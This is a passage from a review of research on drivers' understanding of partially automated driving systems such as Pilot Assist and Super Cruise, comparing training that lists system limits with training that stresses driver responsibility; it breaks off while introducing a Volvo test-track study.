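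Limits that drivers had read about but not encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. This was useful in the simulator, where the warnings that faded were false, but on the road drivers lost true warnings as well. A driver who never encounters a problem cannot tell whether the warning was wrong or the problem is just rare, so Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the limits periodically.

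Drivers' trust can settle within a few hours, but they may not encounter a particular limit for months. DeGuzman cites a 2016 survey by Dikmen and Burns in which 62% of Tesla Autopilot users had experienced at least one unexpected behaviour, but only 14% had experienced two or more. Drivers who experience one may not know what caused it, and so may not connect it with any limit in the manual.

However, trust doesn't always keep growing with use. In DeGuzman's survey, owners who used adaptive cruise control on most drives trusted it slightly less than occasional users did (by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, p = 0.054). *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) summarises a 2025 road study by Metz and colleagues of a prototype Level 3 car. With repeated use, drivers' mental models became more accurate and they felt safer,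 but their overall trust did not increase.

### A month with Pilot Assist

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied what drivers do as they get used to a Level 2 system. They lent Volvo S90 cars to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with continuous steering support. Every driver first had about 90 minutes of individual training, ending with a supervised drive on a motorway or similar road. This resembles the familiarisation that the Delft researchers recommend.

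The drivers then used the cars as they would their own, while cameras recorded them. Analysts worked out how much of the time on such roads each driver spent on tasks that need the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. The three groups took part at different times between 2016 and 2019:

| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Using Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Using Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
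|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In the second fortnight, their distraction with the system on was more than three times as high. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start.

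The rise in groups A and B is weak evidence of growing complacency because it comes from very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for one hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours. A quarter of 0.6 hours is nine minutes, so one or two drivers eating breakfast could account for much of group B's figure. For group A, the rise in overall distraction was not statistically significant. Group C provides far more data, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist, and shows hardly any change over the month.

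Group C's drivers also covered more distance and had newer software, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the training for groups A and B emphasised its limits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a later version of the paper, suggests that drivers may become distracted sooner if they drive a lot in conditions where the system performs well.

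A training session at the start did not keep these drivers attentive. Reagan and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped. They also did not report testing what the drivers knew, so the distracted drivers may have understood that they were supposed to watch the road.

Drivers show some judgement about when to use the systems. Carey's *Trust but Verify* describes research for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, in which drivers used the systems more when the road was less demanding, although their attention to driving tended to drop after weeks of use.

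### New habits

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about how their driving had changed since they began using assistance systems. Many of the drivers' examples concern parking aids, warnings or cruise control, so they show how habits form but not how often Level 2 drivers stop watching the road.

One driver stopped at traffic lights and could not remember how, because adaptive cruise control had followed the car ahead to a stop. Another time, with no car ahead, the driver noticed that the car was not slowing for a red light and had to brake quickly. The system responded only to other vehicles, not to traffic lights. When the car ahead stopped at a light, the system's smooth stop would have looked the same as if it had responded to the light itself, so ordinary use gave the driver no reason to notice the difference.

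The same driver admitted switching the system on when tired, despite knowing that driving at all was probably a mistake. This resembles the case of the exhausted nurse, and better knowledge of the system would not have prevented it.

Another driver, who normally stayed 10 km/h below the speed limit, set the cruise control at the limit and drove faster. A driver who was accustomed to blind-spot warnings assumed that no warning meant no vehicle was there, even in a car without the system. A few habits improved; one driver kept further from the car in front to avoid setting off the collision warning. But the researchers heard about more changes for the worse than for the better.

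How a system responds when the driver steps in may also affect habits. Some Level 2 systems switch off when the driver steers, while others allow small corrections and stay on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 regular users. Those whose cars allow shared steering were 40–48% less likely than the others to say they would keep driving hands-free in situations that most people would find unnerving. Alexandra Mueller, who led the research, suggests that drivers may put off intervening if they have to keep reactivating the system. Again, these are stated intentions, and the cars also differ in other ways.

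Some drivers now use Level 2 systems almost everywhere. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes an Uber driver in San Francisco who uses Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name, on city streets as well as motorways. The 95% figure is his estimate of his own use, so it is weak evidence about Tesla owners in general.

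Economist Enterprise, part of The Economist Group, surveyed more than 1,000 people who work in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology in ten countries, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). Asked about the leading cause of safety problems, 30% chose misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance. Two-thirds believed that advertising overstates what the systems can do. The survey recorded professional opinions rather than observations of drivers, and the Italian brake maker Brembo paid for it.

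### When the software changes

A driver's mental model can also go out of date when the carmaker changes the system. During the Volvo study, a dealer twice updated Pilot Assist at routine services, though the researchers hadn't requested it. The paperwork confirmed each update but gave little detail about what had changed.

After the first update, in June 2017, a researcher who knew the cars took a test drive and found that the automated steering now stayed on in places where it used to cut out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. The second update, in July 2018, changed the warnings that tell drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. Volvo representatives later said that the company had meant to make steering support available more of the time, and that the updates also let drivers steer more before the support cut out.

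An owner may learn that the steering cuts out at certain exits, and still believe it after an update during a service has fixed the problem. This mistake is fairly harmless, because the owner will take over when there is no need. If an update removed an ability or made it less reliable, the owner would expect too much. Even a real improvement has a drawback, because when the system cuts out less often, the driver has fewer reminders of its limits.

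The Volvo study cannot show how owners cope with such changes, because each driver used only one version of the software. It also cannot show that the updates caused the differences between the groups. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan says the researchers "couldn't say for sure they were related to the software changes".

Updates can also change what drivers have to do. TechSpot reports that earlier versions of Tesla's system required drivers to move the steering wheel periodically, while Tesla now uses a cabin camera to check that they are watching the road. The latest version also has five driving styles, from "sloth" to "Mad Max", which change how the car behaves in traffic. A single familiarisation session covers only the version installed at the time, so a driver who learned the system in 2020 would need to relearn parts of it,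 as would someone who bought that driver's old car and had the system explained from the original manual.

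## Does explaining what the system can and cannot do change how drivers use it?

Explaining a system's limits to owners before they drive is the obvious remedy for their patchy knowledge of them. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, tested several ways of doing this in two experiments for the AAA Foundation, each with 60 drivers. Average scores on a knowledge test rose in every group, but no kind of training led to measurably better decisions about when to switch the system off.

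### Higher scores, similar decisions

For their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited drivers around State College, Pennsylvania, and divided them into three groups of 20. Everyone watched a video about adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance and Highway Driving Assist, a Level 2 system made by Hyundai. The video explained what each system does, how to switch it on and off, and where it may not work, such as in fog or on roads with faded lane markings.

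One group received only this explanation. Another also learned about common driver mistakes, such as trusting the system too much or assuming it is safe to use a phone. The feedback group took a knowledge test before the video, saw the correct answers and discussed their errors with the experimenter. The other two groups took the same test without feedback, and everyone repeated it after the video.

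| Training | Adaptive cruise control | Lane-keeping assistance | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 70% → 82% | 81% → 87% | 60% → 75% |
| Video plus drivers' mistakes | 75% → 86% | 80% → 90% | 65% → 76% |
| Video plus feedback | 62% → 91% | 80% → 92% | 64% → 80% |

All of these rises were statistically significant except the one for lane-keeping assistance in the video-only group (p = 0.077). The feedback group improved most, and the type of training accounted for about 7% of the variation in improvement. But nearly all of that group's advantage was in adaptive cruise control, where it had started with the lowest score. Its members had also seen the answers to the questions they were asked again after the video, so some of the gain may come from remembering those answers rather than from better understanding.

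The drivers then completed nine simulator drives of up to two minutes each. One drive was only a check that they could work the controls. In most of the others, the system reached a limit, such as a dark tunnel or a sharp curve, but two had no limit. The researchers told drivers to switch the system off when they thought it had reached its limits. The simulated systems worked properly throughout, so drivers had to rely on what they knew about the limits and could not wait for a failure.

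Each group made the right decision between 68% and 72% of the time, with no significant difference between groups. The type of training also made no measurable difference to how quickly drivers switched the system off, accounting for 0.2% of the variation. In each group, more than 80% of the correct switch-offs came after the limit had begun, and these took about ten seconds on average.

Training did appear to affect steering. Drivers who had learned about common mistakes weaved less within their lane than the feedback group, by about nine centimetres on the usual measure. But nobody drove the simulator before the training, so these drivers may have been steadier to begin with. Other experiments compare lists of limits with messages about responsibility more directly.

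### Learning in a real car

The second experiment used 60 new drivers in four groups of 15. One group watched a video, and another worked through it by answering questions. The other two groups learned in a Hyundai on a test track, one as passengers and the other at the wheel. All four groups received the same information about the system's limits and drivers' mistakes, but those on the track also encountered mock roadworks and a sharp curve.

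The researchers tested each system in three simulated situations. For the Level 2 system, these were rain, a sharp curve and roadworks, which makes 45 decisions per group:

| Training | Level 2 knowledge before | Level 2 knowledge after | Right decisions with the Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched a video | 74% | 81% | 34 of 45 |
| Answered questions in a video | 80% | 93% | 30 of 45 |
| Rode in the car | 79% | 96% | 35 of 45 |
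| Drove the car | 76% | 90% | 33 of 45 |

The group that answered questions knew much more about the Level 2 system after training than the group that only watched. It made four fewer correct decisions with the system, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Across all three systems, training in the car improved knowledge somewhat more than video did, but it did not lead to significantly better decisions. The type of training accounted for about 3% of the variation in knowledge.

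Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in the car may still help in situations that resemble the training, but their counts support this inconsistently. On a sharp curve with the Level 2 system, 29 of the 30 drivers trained in the car switched it off, compared with 23 of the 30 trained by video. But on a sharp curve with adaptive cruise control, the figures were 18 and 19. At the simulated roadworks they were 18 and 17, although the drivers trained in the car had been through roadworks on the track that day.

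Among drivers who correctly switched off adaptive cruise control, those who had driven on the track took 9.8 seconds to do so, compared with 5.6 seconds for those who had ridden as passengers. Those who had driven also trusted the systems less after the test, so lower trust apparently did not make them switch off faster.

There were 28 collisions across the 540 trials. Twelve happened on the sharp curve with adaptive cruise control, where drivers apparently did not anticipate the curve or did not realise that the system would not slow down for it. Another eight happened in heavy traffic, the one situation in which the researchers made the system fail. Some of those drivers were unsure whether the car would slow down, and others switched the system off too late to brake in time.

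### What these experiments could have missed

Neither experiment had an untrained group. All 120 drivers had heard an explanation of the systems' limits before they reached the simulator, so the results compare different explanations and cannot show whether an explanation is better than none. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which information from owner's manuals did not help drivers of a Level 2 car decide when to take over. That result is discouraging for manuals, but it is weak evidence about whether a lesson with feedback or a session on a track would help.

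The groups were also small. In the first experiment, each group made 160 decisions about limits. By a rough calculation, the experiment had about an even chance of detecting an improvement of ten percentage points in the share of correct decisions from one kind of training. It would most likely have missed a five-point improvement, though that could matter a great deal across millions of cars.

In the second experiment, drivers trained in the car made 67% of their decisions correctly, and those trained by video made 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about eleven percentage points worse for training in the car to about five points better. This interval is too narrow because it treats each driver's nine decisions as independent. The experiment therefore makes a large overall advantage for training in the car unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. For a single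 situation such as the roadworks, with 30 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit of twenty percentage points.

### Abilities or limits?

Researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute recruited 55 drivers with no hands-on experience of Level 2 systems for an experiment published in 2026. Twenty received minimal instruction. They were told that the car would steer and control its speed, but that they had to watch the road and take over when an alert sounded.

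Another 15 received a capability-focused briefing, which explained how the cameras detect other vehicles and why bad weather makes them less accurate. The remaining 20 received a limitation-focused briefing about the conditions in which the system might perform poorly and the driver's need to take over. The two briefings lasted about five minutes and shared much of their content, including a warning that alerts could come late in poor visibility. The researchers did not check what the drivers had understood from them.

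After a short practice, everyone supervised the system for 15 minutes on a simulated motorway. They rated their trust in it from 0 to 100 at four points in the session:

| Average trust | Before the briefing | After the briefing | After practice | After the main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Capability-focused | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Limitation-focused | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

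Trust rose in all three groups, mostly during the practice drive, and the briefings had no measurable effect on the rise. The drivers who had just heard about the system's limits ended with the highest average trust, though the difference could be due to chance. Watching the car drive well for a few minutes seems to have affected trust more than a five-minute briefing on when it might not.

Drivers given the limitation-focused briefing did not report less mind-wandering either. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how much of the drive they had spent thinking about other things, they averaged 39. The other groups averaged 28 and 29, and the difference was again not significant. Across all the drivers, those whose trust rose more also reported more mind-wandering, but the correlation was weak (0.30). It also does not establish whether trust led to mind-wandering, since an uneventful drive could cause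 both.

The researchers tracked the drivers' eyes for 24 seconds around the moment when another vehicle cut in. All three groups scanned the road and mirrors similarly. Drivers in the capability-focused group spent more time looking at the instrument displays, perhaps because they understood them better. At Level 2 this has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the displays do not indicate a silent failure.

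At the end of the drive, the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle, and an alert prompted the driver to take over. The capability-focused group responded in a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the limitation-focused group and 2.7 seconds for the group with minimal instruction. Only the difference between the capability-focused and limitation-focused groups was statistically significant (p = 0.015). The capability-focused group was not significantly faster than the group with minimal instruction (p = 0.14).

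The capability-focused group's advantage over the limitation-focused group may not be entirely due to the briefing. Its drivers were about seven years younger on average, and there were only 15 of them. The limitation-focused group also had little chance to use what it had learned, because the weather and lane markings stayed good. The warning about limits apparently did not keep drivers generally alert, but the experiment did not test whether it helps them when they reach one of those limits.

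### Names and first impressions

Earlier experiments found larger effects when the introduction did more to raise or lower drivers' expectations. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a 2018 German simulator study by Körber and colleagues. Forty people drove a Level 3 car after reading material intended either to raise or to lower their trust. The trust-raising group looked at a side task for longer and were less likely to step in when the automation's safety was questionable. They also reacted more slowly and were more likely to crash when they had to take over to avoid a collision.

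So an introduction can change how drivers behave. But Körber and colleagues compared a favourable introduction with an unfavourable one and had no neutral version, so their comparison cannot show which of the two changed drivers' usual behaviour. Level 3 allows drivers to look away, so the longer glances were not a mistake in themselves. The slower takeovers and the crashes are more worrying.

Singer and Jenness tested training closer to what happens in a showroom. Ninety drivers learned to use Super Cruise, Cadillac's Level 2 system, under one of two invented names. The "DriveAssist" material emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the "AutonoDrive" material emphasised its abilities and how much work it would save. Both versions contained the same safety information and were presented through a booklet, a video or a live demonstration on the road.

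When asked about the driver's job, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep watching the road and be ready to drive. But they had quite different ideas of what the car could do. The AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight of the situations described, including one with a deer walking towards the road. They also said they would be more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using the system.

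The drivers then used the system for about 35 minutes on a real motorway. The AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel for 88% of the analysed time and their feet away from the pedals for 70%, compared with 77% and 54% for the DriveAssist group. None of this was misuse, because Super Cruise permits hands-free driving and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. The difference suggests that the AutonoDrive group was more confident, although some drivers may have copied the AutonoDrive booklet and video, which showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head.

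The experiment changed the name, pictures, wording and tone together, so it cannot show how much the name alone mattered. A carmaker that changed only the name might see a smaller effect.

Driving the car narrowed some of the differences in belief, but mainly by making the better-informed group more confident in the system. Before the drive, 27% of DriveAssist drivers wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high; afterwards, 62% did. In Beggiato and Krems's simulator study, experience made drivers' beliefs more accurate, but those drivers had encountered the system's failures. Drivers who encounter few problems on a motorway can easily overestimate what the car can handle.

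Near the end of the mapped road, the system handed control back without advance notice, using a beep and a flashing red light. The type of training significantly affected how many drivers took the wheel within four seconds, but the system's name did not. Drivers who had seen the live demonstration were the least likely to respond that quickly. Watching someone else use the system without trouble may have reassured some of them. The researcher in the passenger seat told slow drivers to take the wheel, so the slowest would have taken longer if they had been alone.

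### Why might a driver who knows the limit leave the system on?

The gap between what drivers know and what they do partly reflects how their knowledge is measured. A driver who scores 90% on a test may still lack the knowledge needed on a particular road. In the first of the 2025 experiments, the test asked whether adaptive cruise control slows to a safe speed for sharp curves. Later, 27% of drivers made the wrong decision at a sharp curve. Because Zhang and colleagues report only total scores, it is unclear whether these drivers knew the answer but didn't use it, or never learned it.

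The decision scores are also imperfect. Pressing the brake switches off adaptive cruise control, and the researchers counted this as a correct decision in the simulator. Almost anybody will brake for a queue of slow traffic, whatever they know about the system, which may be why 98% were right in heavy traffic in the first experiment. The scores for lane-keeping assistance have the opposite problem. A driver can steer safely through faded markings without switching the system off, but the researchers counted this as wrong.

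Even allowing for these problems, some drivers probably knew about a limit but failed to act on it, possibly because they did not recognise the situation. In the second experiment, only 10 of the 60 drivers responded correctly when the vehicle ahead hid a lane marking from the lane-keeping system. This is easy to miss, because drivers who can see the road well have little reason to wonder what the camera can detect.

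In the first experiment, only 43% of drivers correctly switched off adaptive cruise control for a tunnel, even though the training had covered poor light. It is harder to believe that they overlooked the tunnel. They may instead have remembered "poor light" as a limit without thinking of a tunnel as an example of it. More varied examples in the training might help, though the researchers did not test that.

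Other drivers may remember the limit too late. This could explain the delays of around ten seconds, but drivers could also have remembered the limit at once and waited to see how the car behaved, and reaction times alone are not enough to establish which happened.

Some direct evidence suggests that drivers expected the car to cope. After the first experiment, a few told the researchers that they had left a system on because they saw no sign of failure. The system was working in this simulator, but on a real road, a driver with the same habit could pass safely through many tunnels before the system failed in one. Singer and Jenness's drivers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, as they became more confident about tight curves after an ordinary motorway trip.

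But overconfidence cannot explain all of the drivers' mistakes. On a moderate motorway curve that the Level 2 system could handle, 42% of drivers made the wrong decision, in most cases presumably by switching the system off unnecessarily. The same people could therefore trust the system too much in a tunnel and too little on a curve. A more frightening lesson might have raised their score for the tunnel only by making them use the system less, even where it worked.

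The existing experiments mostly cannot separate these reasons, but a fairly simple one could. Researchers could pause the simulator just before the system reaches a limit and ask drivers what they see ahead and what they expect the car to do. A driver who does not mention the hidden lane marking has not noticed it. One who mentions it but expects the car to steer normally has either forgotten the limit or does not believe it applies, and asking about the limit would show which. The pause would also remind drivers to think about the road, so a second group would have to drive without it.

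## Do reminders of responsibility work better than lists of limits?

Few drivers could keep forty limits in mind, and those who know a limit may still leave the system on when the car reaches it. DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez therefore tried a lesson that covers fewer limits and concentrates on the driver's job. In a simulator, drivers given this lesson made fewer long glances away from the road and took over earlier than drivers who had worked through a list of limits. The study was too small to show whether the lesson also reduces crashes. On a test track in Sweden, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle even though they had read or heard about both the system's limits and their own responsibility.

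### Two eight-minute videos

DeGuzman made two training videos about adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, based on the systems in the 2021 Toyota Corolla. Both begin by explaining what the systems do, how they use cameras and other sensors, and how far ahead the cruise control can detect a vehicle.

The limitation-focused video then lists 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control may not work and 21 in which lane-keeping assistance may not, showing three or four still pictures at a time. Even if this list filled all eight minutes, viewers would have less than 12 seconds for each situation.

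The responsibility-focused video has only two situations, each played twice. In one, a slower car cuts in while the driver is looking at a phone, and the cruise control cannot brake in time. In the replay, the driver is watching the road, sees the car moving over and brakes. In the other, the lane markings are missing and the car drifts into the next lane. The driver crashes when looking at the phone but steers back when paying attention.

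The responsibility-focused video also teaches two limits, using footage of a driver crashing. DeGuzman acknowledges that the footage may have held people's attention better than the still pictures. Comparing the videos can show which lesson works better, but not how much of the difference comes from the message about responsibility.

### Better judgement or more caution?

In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) first tested the videos on 61 drivers in Canada, over video calls. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) About half had used both systems at least five times, and the others had never used either. The drivers watched the same 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight after it and at least four weeks later, and each time described what they would do if both systems were on. Eight of the clips contained a reason to take over.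 Nobody told the drivers whether their answers were right.

Counting only missed takeovers would be misleading, because a driver who takes over in every clip never misses one. DeGuzman and Donmez used signal detection theory again, this time measuring sensitivity with *d*′ ("d-prime") and bias with *c*. Both depend on *H*, the share of takeover situations in which the driver would take over, and *F*, the share of safe situations in which the driver would take over.

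The theory assumes that each situation gives the driver an impression of danger, and that the driver takes over when this impression is stronger than some threshold. Impressions vary from one situation to the next. Plotted on a graph, they form one bell curve for safe situations and another, further to the right, for situations that need a takeover. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

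*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The threshold lies −z(*F*) from the centre of the safe curve and −z(*H*) from the centre of the takeover curve. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the gap between the centres, and averaging them gives *c*, the threshold's distance from the midpoint. A negative *c* means the driver takes over readily, whether or not it is necessary.

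Suppose that a lesson changes a driver's answers like this:

| | *H* | *F* | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.253 | −0.524 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After the lesson | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.842 | 0.050 | 0.79 | −0.45 |

Necessary takeovers rise from 60% to 80%, but unnecessary ones also rise, from 30% to 52%. Sensitivity stays at about 0.8, so the driver has become warier but no better at telling when a takeover is needed. If situations that need a takeover and those that don't were equally common, the share of correct decisions would fall slightly, from 65% to 64%.

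In the real study, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two videos. Drivers who were new to the systems got better at telling the clips apart after either video and were still better at the follow-up. Experienced drivers did not improve measurably. The study had no untrained group, so some of the newcomers' improvement may have come from seeing the same clips again.

The videos differed in their effect on bias. Both made drivers more inclined to take over, but straight after training the limitation-focused group was significantly more inclined to do so than the responsibility-focused group (p = 0.007). On a separate knowledge questionnaire, the limitation-focused group also tended to answer that the systems would fail, whatever the situation. Neither difference remained at the follow-up. DeGuzman suggests that drivers may have forgotten some of the listed limitations by then.

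Trust followed a similar pattern. Both videos reduced drivers' trust in the systems in situations where they needed to take over, which is what a trainer would want. In safe situations, the group shown the limitation-focused video trusted the systems less than the other group did, although average trust in both groups stayed between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale.

### Put off by the list

Interviews at the end of the first session suggest why a long list of limits might make people wary. Fifteen people in the limitation-focused group complained that the systems had too many limits. Among those in this group who had never used the systems, 44% became less interested in using them, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. However, DeGuzman found no significant link between the type of video and the change in interest. Two people said they would not use the systems at all. One objected,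 "you still have to pay full attention so it's like, what's the point?"

DeGuzman treats drivers' loss of interest in partial automation as a drawback because these systems may prevent some crashes. But Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, class partial automation as a convenience feature and warn against assuming that it has the same safety benefits as features like automatic emergency braking. If its safety benefit is small, a driver who reads a list of limits and decides not to use the system loses little protection.

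A list of limits can also have the opposite effect. Two newcomers in the limitation-focused group said they would feel more comfortable doing other things at the wheel, since they now knew where the systems would fail and could relax elsewhere. This conclusion is natural but dangerous at Level 2, where the systems can fail without warning in conditions that look good. The responsibility-focused video did not prevent such reasoning either. Across both groups, nine of the 62 people interviewed expected to do more side tasks with the systems on after training, while 31% expected to do fewer.

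Both groups cited the system's limits and the driver's role as reasons for planning fewer side tasks. In the responsibility-focused group, seven people mentioned how little the sensors can detect and three mentioned the driver's role. In the limitation-focused group, six mentioned the driver's role and four the number of limits. Some drivers apparently worked out their role from the list of limits, while others learned about the limits from the video about their role.

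Twenty-five people had used the systems by the follow-up, and only three of them reported encountering a limit. This supports DeGuzman's practical case against long lists, because drivers will forget most items on a list before they need them. It also means drivers had little chance to find out whether either lesson had prepared them.

### Shorter glances and earlier takeovers

The video-call study measured only stated intentions and knowledge. To measure behaviour, DeGuzman tested 40 drivers in a simulator and summarised the experiment in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). Fourteen drivers watched no training video, 13 watched one focused on the systems' limitations and 13 watched one focused on the driver's responsibility. Some drivers in each group had used the systems before.

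All 40 drivers had attention monitoring. An eye tracker measured how long they looked away from the road, and a red icon appeared after three seconds and a beep after four. The experiment therefore tested whether a lesson adds anything when the car already reminds drivers to look up.

DeGuzman mounted a screen beside the dashboard with a task similar to searching for a song, to give drivers a reason to look away. She told them they could earn a bonus for doing well at both the driving and the task, although everyone received it. After a practice drive in which the car ahead braked suddenly twice, they completed four drives of about six and a half minutes each, with two events per drive.

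In four of the eight events, another vehicle moved into the driver's lane, a situation covered in both videos. In the other four, traffic ahead braked, which neither video covered. Each kind of event came in a mild version that adaptive cruise control could handle and a severe one that it could not. Every event had an earlier warning sign, such as a car in the next lane closing on a slow lorry, which suggested that the car might pull out.

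The responsibility-focused group compared with the others as follows:

| Measure, across all events | Against no training | Against limitation-focused training |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the task of 3 seconds or more, before any sign of trouble | 75% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Rate of such glances once signs appeared | 84% lower | No significant difference |
| Share of time looking at the signs | No significant difference | Higher |
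| Timing of takeovers | Earlier | Earlier |
| Whether drivers took over | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Smallest gap to the vehicle ahead | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The limitation-focused group did no better than the untrained group on any measure of glances or takeovers.

The earlier takeovers are the most persuasive result. They occurred in both kinds of event, including the braking events that the video had not covered. The difference from the limitation-focused group was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but the difference from the untrained group was less certain (p = 0.04). DeGuzman suggests that these drivers had less doubt about whose job it was to act. They may also have acted earlier because they were more often looking at the signs of trouble, at least compared with the limitation-focused group.

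Other benefits appeared only in the lane-change events. In these, the responsibility-focused group spent less time looking at the task than the untrained group, and their glances at it were shorter on average. They also had 4.7 times the odds of preparing before the other vehicle began its manoeuvre, for instance by moving a foot towards the brake. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 13.8, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The drivers seem to have recognised something they had seen in the video. But the limitation-focused group had also learned about vehicles changing lanes, as one item among many, and gained no such advantage. A few vivid examples may prepare drivers better than a full list, whatever message accompanies them.

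It is less clear that the responsibility-focused group paid more attention to the road in general. Before any sign of trouble, the three groups spent similar shares of their time looking at the road and at the task, and made similar numbers of glances of two seconds or more. But the responsibility-focused group made fewer glances of at least three seconds, the length that triggered the alert. These drivers seem to have split a similar amount of time on the task into shorter glances, which is probably safer than looking away for longer at a stretch.

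The attention monitoring also failed to show a visual alert in about 39% of the periods when it should have shown at least one. A lesson might add less in a car that detects nearly every long glance away from the road.

Training had no measurable effect on the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead, although earlier takeovers should leave more room to brake. The whole experiment had only 16 collisions, too few for DeGuzman to compare the groups. She also tested around twenty measures of glances and driving, so even if training had no effect, about one would be expected to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance by chance.

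Trust after the drives did not differ significantly either. It averaged 3.9 out of 7 in the responsibility-focused group and 4.2 in the limitation-focused group, and was slightly higher in the untrained group. Scores on a test of the systems' limits were also similar. The responsibility-focused lesson therefore changed behaviour without a measurable change in trust or knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found almost the reverse, with test scores rising but decisions remaining similar. All of this happened within about two hours of the video, and nobody has yet shown that the effect lasts a week.

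### Combining limits with the driver's role

A carmaker can teach both lessons, and DeGuzman recommends testing a combination. Zheng, Mason and colleagues (2023) came close to such a test in *Pilot study*, which looked at adaptive cruise control. One group of drivers received basic training from owner's manuals, including the system's limits. Another received the same training plus an explanation of the driver's role and responsibilities.

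According to DeGuzman, drivers who also learned about their role used adaptive cruise control for more of their time in the simulator and trusted it more. Perhaps a list of failures is less alarming when drivers also know what to do about them. The fuller training also narrowed the differences between younger and older adults. After training, the older adults had reported less trust and a higher workload than the younger adults.

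More use is a benefit only if drivers use the system in suitable conditions and keep watching the road, so this result does not show that the combined training is safer. It does suggest that explaining the driver's role can partly offset the discouraging effect of a list of limits. The result is only loosely comparable with DeGuzman's simulator study, because Zheng and colleagues added material on responsibility to a lesson on limits and did not test it alone.

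### Being told and feeling answerable

The Delft researchers recommend reminding drivers that they are accountable, which goes further than teaching them to pay attention. Psychologists tested a similar idea in the 1990s as a remedy for automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates instead of looking for other evidence. The bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid when it is wrong. A driver who overlooks an obstacle because the display shows a clear road makes an error of omission.

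Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested social accountability with two groups of people and found that it reduced automation bias, as the title of their paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, indicates. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported fewer errors among people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

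Results from trained pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested pilots in simulated flights where the automation could lead them into either kind of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Perhaps they already felt responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter's demand added little. But in a further analysis, pilots who said they felt strongly accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

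This further analysis gives some support to the idea that felt responsibility matters, but it shows only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If so, persuading a careless pilot to feel accountable might not lead to more checking. The failure of imposed accountability is better evidence about reminders, because the researchers controlled that part of the study.

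Drivers also differ from people in these experiments, who expect to justify their decisions to a researcher and so have a reason to be careful on every trial. A driver who is told "you are responsible" at a dealership will rarely have to explain a four-second glance at a phone, because such a glance usually has no consequences.

### Watching the obstacle and waiting for the car

The most troubling evidence about both kinds of lesson comes from Volvo. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The car drove almost perfectly for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved round an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish, and the driver had about three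 seconds to react.

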